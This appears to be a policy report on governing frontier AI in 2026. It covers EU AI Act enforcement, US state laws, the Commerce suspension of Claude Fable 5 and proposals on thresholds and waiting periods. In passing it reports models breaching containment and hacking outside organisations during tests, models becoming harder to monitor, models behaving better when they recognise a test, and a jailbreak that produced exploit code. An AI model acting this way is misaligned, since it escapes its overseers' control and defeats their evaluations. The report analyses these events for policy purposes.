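The Act's automatic steps all come early, and they lead to documents and tests rather than a halt. After the incident report arrives, every further step is discretionary. The Act has nothing like the 90-day deadline that US banking law sets for action on critically undercapitalized banks. If the February evaluation went badly, the Commission could keep talking to the company indefinitely without having to explain in writing why the model was still on sale. Congress tried to end this kind of forbearance among bank supervisors.

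The case for that freedom is that a bank supervisor who sees a ratio below 2 percent knows roughly what it means, whereas the evaluation of an AI model may depend on a disputed test. Withdrawing a model also affects the businesses that have built on it. These points support letting the Commission choose which measure to take, but they are a weaker reason for letting it take none without explanation.

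### What the Commission has done since August

Before its powers began, the Commission depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a model for cybersecurity work, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not secured access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. But at the end of July, officials said both companies had informally told them about their models' break-ins at outside organisations before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

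The first formal step came in late August, when the EU sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said about ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety and about 20 were asked about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

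In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time providers got their most advanced models under control, and noted that the Commission could have models restricted, withdrawn or recalled. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission was building secure environments to test models itself. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was examining two advanced models. TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA* reports that the agency received GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5 until September. It is unclear whether ENISA obtained either model through the formal power of evaluation or by agreement.

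Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on the Euronews report. Members of the scientific panel contributed questions. The companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

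The Commission's account of that meeting, from 25 November, mentions no qualified alert, and the Commission had not publicly announced a market restriction or a fine under these rules by then. An open letter from three civil-society organisations, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged it to be ready to escalate, first to evaluations and then to market removal and fines. Less than four months after the powers began, it is too early to conclude that the Commission's caution means it is choosing not to enforce the rules. It was reasonable for the Commission to ask for facts first and, after finding the answers inadequate, to ask again with legal force.

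The AI Office has limited resources, however. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in its safety unit. The open letter also objects that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Without that capacity, even the automatic part of the schedule depends on developers being honest.

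### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

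New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law, and the two now use the same compute and revenue figures. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

Neither law gives an official the power to stop a release. The US federal government did so by other means in the case of Claude Fable 5. Both legislatures first passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the amendments removed it.

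Outside audits have fared slightly better. California's SB 1047 would have required them, but its SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. New York does not require audits either. Of the three states, only Illinois does, under SB 315. An audit can reveal that a developer is not following its own framework. But unless a bad finding triggers a further duty, the audit only informs the state about a dangerous model and gives it no new power to act.

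Obligations under the state laws therefore begin automatically, as they do under the Act, but the state laws lack most of the further steps that the Act allows. A developer that reports an alarming incident to California on time, and has followed its own framework, has met its obligations even if it keeps selling the model unchanged.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

All these laws, and several draft treaties, use training compute thresholds to help determine which models they cover, although compute becomes a weaker indicator of danger as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years from now. The presumption would no longer cover it, even though it would be just as capable. The threshold can also cover too much, since a large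 model trained for a narrow range of uses may be less dangerous than a small one trained on laboratory protocols.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that regulators have no other measure that can trigger a duty before training begins, or with so little dispute about whether it applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and recommends that lawmakers make it possible to replace the metric as well as update the number.

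The EU rules follow that advice more closely than the American ones. A provider can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model on other grounds. SB 53 provides for annual recommendations on updating its definitions, but the legislature would have to adopt them. A small developer with a dangerous model can fall outside the law's main duties.

The EU's correction for wrongly included models is stronger than its correction for missed ones, because a provider whose model is wrongly included has every reason to say so. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to notify the Commission, which must learn of it from the panel, the press or an incident. The criticism is therefore right about models that the threshold misses, and it becomes more serious as training becomes more efficient. It does not show that compute is a bad trigger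 for notification, because an unnecessary notification is a very small burden on a developer. Compute would be a poor basis for a hold, but none of these laws uses it for that.

### Models that stay inside the company

The other main criticism is that the EU duties may not cover the models that have caused the most trouble. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for those purposes. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts concludes that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the Act, so it may not cover incidents during tests. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked all began in tests.

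Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, replies that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases. The Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding as the articles are, offer some support. They exempt a provider's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. A model that researchers are still testing probably qualifies for this exemption, but one that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products arguably doesn't.

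A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico, this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes with the companies. Even if the courts accept this reading, the duties to test the model, secure it and reduce its risks would begin only after the escape, although they would have been most useful before it.

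California's law is clearer here. It applies once a developer has begun training a frontier model, and a large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. The large developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months, but the state cannot order the developer to change anything in response.

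The EU has a problem with remedies as well as with the scope of the definition. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are measures against a product on the market. A developer that had kept its model in-house could comply with all three and still train it further or use it to build the next one. The Commission could at most ask for measures to reduce the risk, and only if the courts agreed that the Act covered the model.

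## A hold ordered by government: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide because of a letter from the US Commerce Department. The department relied on export control law rather than an AI statute, and had never before applied that law to the use of an AI model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that provided for voluntary testing of such models and expressly did not authorise a licensing requirement.

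### Executive Order 14409

The order followed a jump in AI's ability to find flaws in software. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic at first let only about 50 organisations use the model.

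The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not make a model covered. The director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting other officials. This could mean setting the threshold or ruling on an individual model, but Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it as giving the director the final say on each model.

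The other task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, and that the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners. The order also has no provision for what happens if the government's tests go badly.

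The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August. The order did not require the agencies to publish the threshold or the framework, and it is unclear how much the finished framework differs from this outline. In this report's terms, the outline combines a secret warning threshold with voluntary independent review.

The order's licensing clause provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. It doesn't stop agencies from using their existing powers under other laws, which a later section of the order expressly preserves.

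### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' same-day report, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

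Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's export control bureau uses to notify a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic now needed a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own non-citizen employees. The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

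The letter cited two legal grounds, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

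According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that Amazon had shown the administration a jailbreak, which raised concern in the White House about China's access to Mythos 5. In Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers had got around the safeguards of Fable 5, not Mythos 5. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

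Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every safeguard in the industry can be beaten in some specific way, so applying the same standard to all developers would halt nearly all new releases. The company also said government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

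Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing beyond what was already available from other models.

### How the hold ended

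Commerce lifted the hold in two steps. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. On 30 June the department removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The licence requirement for Fable 5 had lasted 18 days.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside computing power for government research. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting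 the controls cited a pledge to address the models' security risks and an agreement to work on "protocols and standards" for future ones.

Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards already in place when the department acted. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In practice, the government had given this one model the kind of approval that the executive order did not authorise.

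### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI accepted a milder hold without any public order. Before launching its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it showed the government what the model could do. On 26 June chief executive Sam Altman said the company would at first release the model only as a preview. At the government's request, access went to selected partners the administration had approved. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release within weeks and warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

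This was close to what the executive order envisaged, with early government access followed by a release to trusted partners, although the agencies still had five weeks to finish the framework. The law did not require OpenAI to agree, but its main rival had just lost two products overnight. Ghaffary and Eastland describe the limited release as a response to pressure from the administration.

### An order without a threshold

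Commerce acted on a reported jailbreak, which is evidence about a model's safeguards more than about its capabilities. No published rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would step in. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find the technique. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A schedule could attach duties to these levels, but someone other than the developer would have to confirm the score.

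The original measurement came from Amazon, whose cloud service also sells access to Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether a government laboratory repeated the measurement before the letter went out. Anthropic said the same day that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

Commerce immediately imposed what amounted to a worldwide hold on a model already in use. It could have given Anthropic a deadline to fix the fault, or limited the licence requirement to the countries covered by the rule it cited. Anthropic mentions no earlier request of that kind in its statement. But Noqta (2026), citing Axios, reports that the administration had previously tried and failed to stop the public release of Mythos 5. If that is right, the jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the order.

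The trigger was discretionary. Lutnick signed the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, later told members of Congress that such letters don't necessarily go through the same process as licences. S&P Global reports that the letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

The hold had no announced end date or condition for lifting it, and Anthropic had no known opportunity to appeal before the hold took effect. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The department lifted the controls a week later.

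### Was the freedom to act justified?

The suspension offers some support for the general argument for discretion, which is that no rule can anticipate everything. Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet Amazon found a way past them within days of the release. Speed also mattered, because a working technique can spread quickly online. A notice period like the 14 days US banks normally get before a reclassification would have left Fable 5 available for most of the time it was actually switched off.

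Hickok acknowledges that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives GAO no role, so outsiders can't check whether officials apply the threshold consistently. Secrecy towards the developer is harder to defend, because the developer needs to know about a fault to repair it.

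The lack of a threshold made the order unpredictable. Although Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for weeks, it could not have known that a narrow jailbreak would get its product suspended, and other developers could not tell what would happen to their own products. Representative Pramila Jayapal raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement, and critics quoted by NDTV Profit argued that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

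The lack of a published standard also left the government open to suspicions of favouritism, because nobody outside it could tell whether it was treating Anthropic and OpenAI alike. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a contract dispute, and the company was suing over it. Before the suspension, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned that the order's provisions on trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The dispute does not prove that the June letter was retaliation. OpenAI received a request where Anthropic received an order, but OpenAI had not yet released its model, which may explain the difference.

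The legal authority was doubtful as well. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

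The department's best reply is probably that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on large numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this reply weak because engineers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the rules don't treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Even if the reply succeeded, it would not explain why a rule about the intelligence services of certain countries should bar a Canadian from using the model.

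The need for speed could justify switching the model off on a Friday evening before anyone had settled these questions, but it does not justify keeping it off for 18 days without a public explanation, an expiry date or a stated condition that Anthropic could meet.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of what each company should do to control its own models. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company commits itself to:

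- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that problems are fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company deals with what they find

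The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

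The four commitments apply to every frontier model from the start, whether or not it has reached a threshold, and do not increase as the model becomes more dangerous. If an auditor finds that the controls have failed, the report goes to the company's board, and the accord requires neither a notification to the government nor a hold. The accord also leaves the Commerce Department free to send another letter like the one of 12 June.

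## The 2026 proposals to make further AI progress depend on safeguards

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals that rely on thresholds. Two months earlier, they had signed a White House accord that set none. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants US regulators to be able to block a model whose safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. Neither company has proposed a number at which its duties would begin. In July, a researcher, Pranav Mehta, had suggested that regulators calculate the required safeguards from a set of scores, much as they calculate how much capital a bank needs.

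### Evaluators inside the company

Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports that Amodei called in June for powers to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests. By September he was also worried about speed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that more capable agents could repeat the Hugging Face break-in. He thought that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

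Amodei uses "pacing the frontier", a phrase his essay links to a staff letter of that name, to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it. He did not ask for a halt. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because current models show the faults that researchers need to study. In his view, slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak to show those faults.

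The first step in Amodei's plan is to install embedded evaluators, outsiders from an organisation such as METR with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work alongside staff in some banks. Anthropic committed to the step alone, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

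Embedded evaluators provide continuous independent review that begins before any threshold is crossed. With GPT-6 Astra, the public did not learn that training had resumed until three weeks afterwards, whereas an embedded evaluator could know the same day. But Mowshowitz finds that the companies have not delivered fully employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators also have no power to stop anything.

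### Powers to block, and a waiting period

Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would supply that power. The law would apply only to frontier developers, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. They would have to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they started training it or using it internally, which would cover the models that the EU AI Act may miss. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. These holds and pauses would be discretionary, but a public authority would impose them.

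The law would also tie the pace of development to capability thresholds, which Amodei prefers to a cap on computing power. If a model exceeded a threshold without a matching improvement in safety, the law would block its training or deployment. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. Anthropic sets the thresholds in its own policy.

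His most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In its full form, a model would build its successor without human involvement. To prevent this, a much more capable new model would be barred from working on future frontier models, except on safety, for an initial 60 to 90 days. This wait, which the agency could extend, would give people time to study the model before it influenced the next one.

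The wait would slow development more as automation sped it up. Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop each model with the previous one's help. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days, reducing output from about three generations a year to two. If AI later shortened the work to 30 days, the same wait would reduce output from about twelve generations a year to four. However good the automation became, generations would still be at least 60 days apart.

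The rule would limit how often a new generation starts to help, but not how large each improvement is. Older models could keep helping during the wait. A law would also need a workable definition of "much more capable", or companies could avoid the wait by disputing whether a new model fits that description.

### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will use the model only for safety and alignment research. In the example above, this would lengthen the 120-day cycle by about 12 percent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a 14-day wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

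The company also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by January. Diario TI reports that dozens of technical staff moved to the safety and security work and that more than 100 were to follow. They had found and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues and set up tightly restricted computing clusters to make the model's weights harder to steal.

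Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the pause will last until the company is better at flagging misuse.

These steps show that a developer can stop work before an incident forces it to. They also put the developer at a competitive disadvantage, since Amodei puts the usual gap between leading US developers at no more than a few months. But he describes them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and Anthropic alone will decide in January whether it has made enough progress. The steps do little to slow the industry as a whole. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

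### OpenAI's thresholds and perplexity

OpenAI published its statement hours after Amodei's essay. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and these limits could change as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. It also proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, or whether the developer can reliably observe what the model is doing. OpenAI chose this test because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

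OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had described the idea eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would commit not to cross a shared limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

The limit would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage and, before each new token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Only the probability it gave to the token that actually came next counts. For a passage of N tokens, the calculation is:

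log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p) over all N tokens

Here p is the probability of the correct token and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose two models read a line of code, "return total / count", one token at a time.

| Correct token | Model A: p | Model A: −ln(p) | Model B: p | Model B: −ln(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| total | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
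| / | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| count | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Average (log-perplexity) | | 0.86 | | 0.67 |

Perplexity is e raised to the average, or about 2.4 for model A and 2.0 for model B, and lower is better. Model A's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to choosing among 2.4 equally likely continuations.

On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose only from 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is an extrapolation, not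 a proposed ceiling.

### What perplexity can reveal about danger

Perplexity has an advantage over tests of particular dangers because it can register a general improvement that leads to abilities nobody thought to test for. Developers can also measure it before they turn the pretrained model into an agent. Unlike training compute, it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power.

But the score does not show which abilities a model has. Pachocki himself writes that nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores. A model at 0.76 might be able to break into computers or only to prove theorems, so the developer still has to test it. The score also does not indicate whether a model will follow instructions or how well its safeguards work.

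Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. During the same period, the company first rated a system High in biology. A schedule based on perplexity alone could therefore have missed the advance that led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

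It would also be difficult to set the margin between a warning threshold and a limit. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Pachocki expects that near this minimum, smaller falls in the score will bring larger gains in intelligence. A warning threshold 0.05 above a limit would then leave less room as models improved.

Scores from different companies are not yet comparable either, because the companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this problem. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its private code. A shared rule would probably need an outside body to measure every company's models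 on the same texts and keep those texts secret so that nobody could train on them.

OpenAI and Pachocki accept much of this and want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. A new low in perplexity could then sensibly trigger enhanced testing, since it suggests that a model may have unfamiliar abilities. But perplexity is too indirect a measure to be the basis for stopping development. OpenAI's first threshold would also need an agreed measure of monitorability. Without one, each developer could declare its own monitoring good enough.

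### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, draws on Basel III, the international bank capital standards agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, which require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. Mehta would similarly require stronger safeguards for riskier AI systems, beginning with those that developers use internally. He calls the extra safeguards "buffers" and bases them on three scores.

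The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R are scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry, respectively. A model with an effective compute of 5 × 10^26 operations, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1 has an ECAR of 4 × 10^25. If the developer connects it to many more internal systems and its reach rises to 0.5, its ECAR rises fivefold to 2 × 10^26 without further training.

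Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how thoroughly experts have tried to break the model. Each hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has deep access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, full access to the model's internals counts as 1.0 and ordinary use through an interface as 0.2. A thousand hours of testing by a fully independent team would count as 200 with ordinary access and 1,000 with full access. This weighting would give developers a reason to grant independent testers deeper access.

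The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to manipulate it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. If ECAR rises, or either of the other scores is low, the developer must apply a larger buffer. This could mean isolating the model from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment or paying for more independent audits. The scores would normally reflect results from recent weeks or months, but a dangerous result on a test chosen in advance would tighten the controls at once.

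Mehta would leave one part of the proposal to judgement. When capabilities surge across the industry, an index would signal that every leading developer may need larger buffers. A government coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide not to raise the buffers.

Regulators cannot yet calculate any of the three scores reliably. Developers can estimate compute and count hours of testing, but no accepted scale exists for autonomy or reach, and Mehta calls his access weights placeholders. The robustness score would need a standard set of tests, and models that recognise a test could behave better during it. Because autonomy is scored against the industry's most autonomous system, an unchanged older model's score falls as newer systems become more autonomous, even though the older model is no less dangerous.

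Mehta recognises that the result might look rigorous without being so. Auditors can check the accounts that determine a bank's capital, but no such accounts exist for AI capability. Banks also manipulate the estimates behind their risk weights, and he expects AI companies to do the same. He would therefore publish scores calculated by a standard method next to each company's own. He proposes testing the scores in pilot exercises first, and his paper contains no experiments.

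### Would developers write their own rules?

All of these plans depend on the developers' knowledge, which gives the companies influence over the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that regulation aimed at the companies with the most lawyers lets them write the rules and shut out competitors. Amodei's plan partly addresses the concern about competitors by exempting smaller companies, although a company would face the full cost of compliance once it reached the frontier.

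Anthropic's lobbying is a more direct reason for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says it aims at minimal oversight, whatever Amodei's essays propose. Diario TI also mentions an Anthropic draft bill, reported in October, that would have overridden state laws. In the November essay, Amodei says federal law should set a minimum that states can build on, and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability for harm.

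The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's plan, which leaves open who would enforce the limits. Under Amodei's plan, a government agency would set the thresholds, but an agency that relied on the companies for its test methods could end up adopting their thresholds. Mehta suggests remedies including employing AI experts within government and making officials wait before they can join an AI developer.

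### Slower progress or a ban

Some politicians consider Amodei's plan far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar objects that slowing the development of AI too powerful for people to control still leads to such AI. Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely.

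Amodei's objection about authoritarian states is weaker against a ban that also covers those states. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. Casar and Sanders's bill could not bind China, so the objection does apply to their bill.

Lawmakers could also combine a ban, which would serve as the red line, with tests, waits and blocking powers that apply below it. Without a ban, a developer that kept improving its safeguards could pass one threshold after another indefinitely. OpenAI comes closer to accepting a final limit when it writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control. But it also wants the limits to evolve, so a developer could treat each one as temporary.

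### A regulator with the power to stop development

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 under criteria the public has never seen makes this a practical concern, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns.

Mehta treats abuse by the state as a major limitation of his own system. Officials could use safety reports for surveillance, demand hidden access to models or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. He does not claim to remove this risk, but he would restrict by law what officials may do with the reports, keep model weights out of them, allow companies to challenge important decisions in court and make the system expire unless legislators renewed it.

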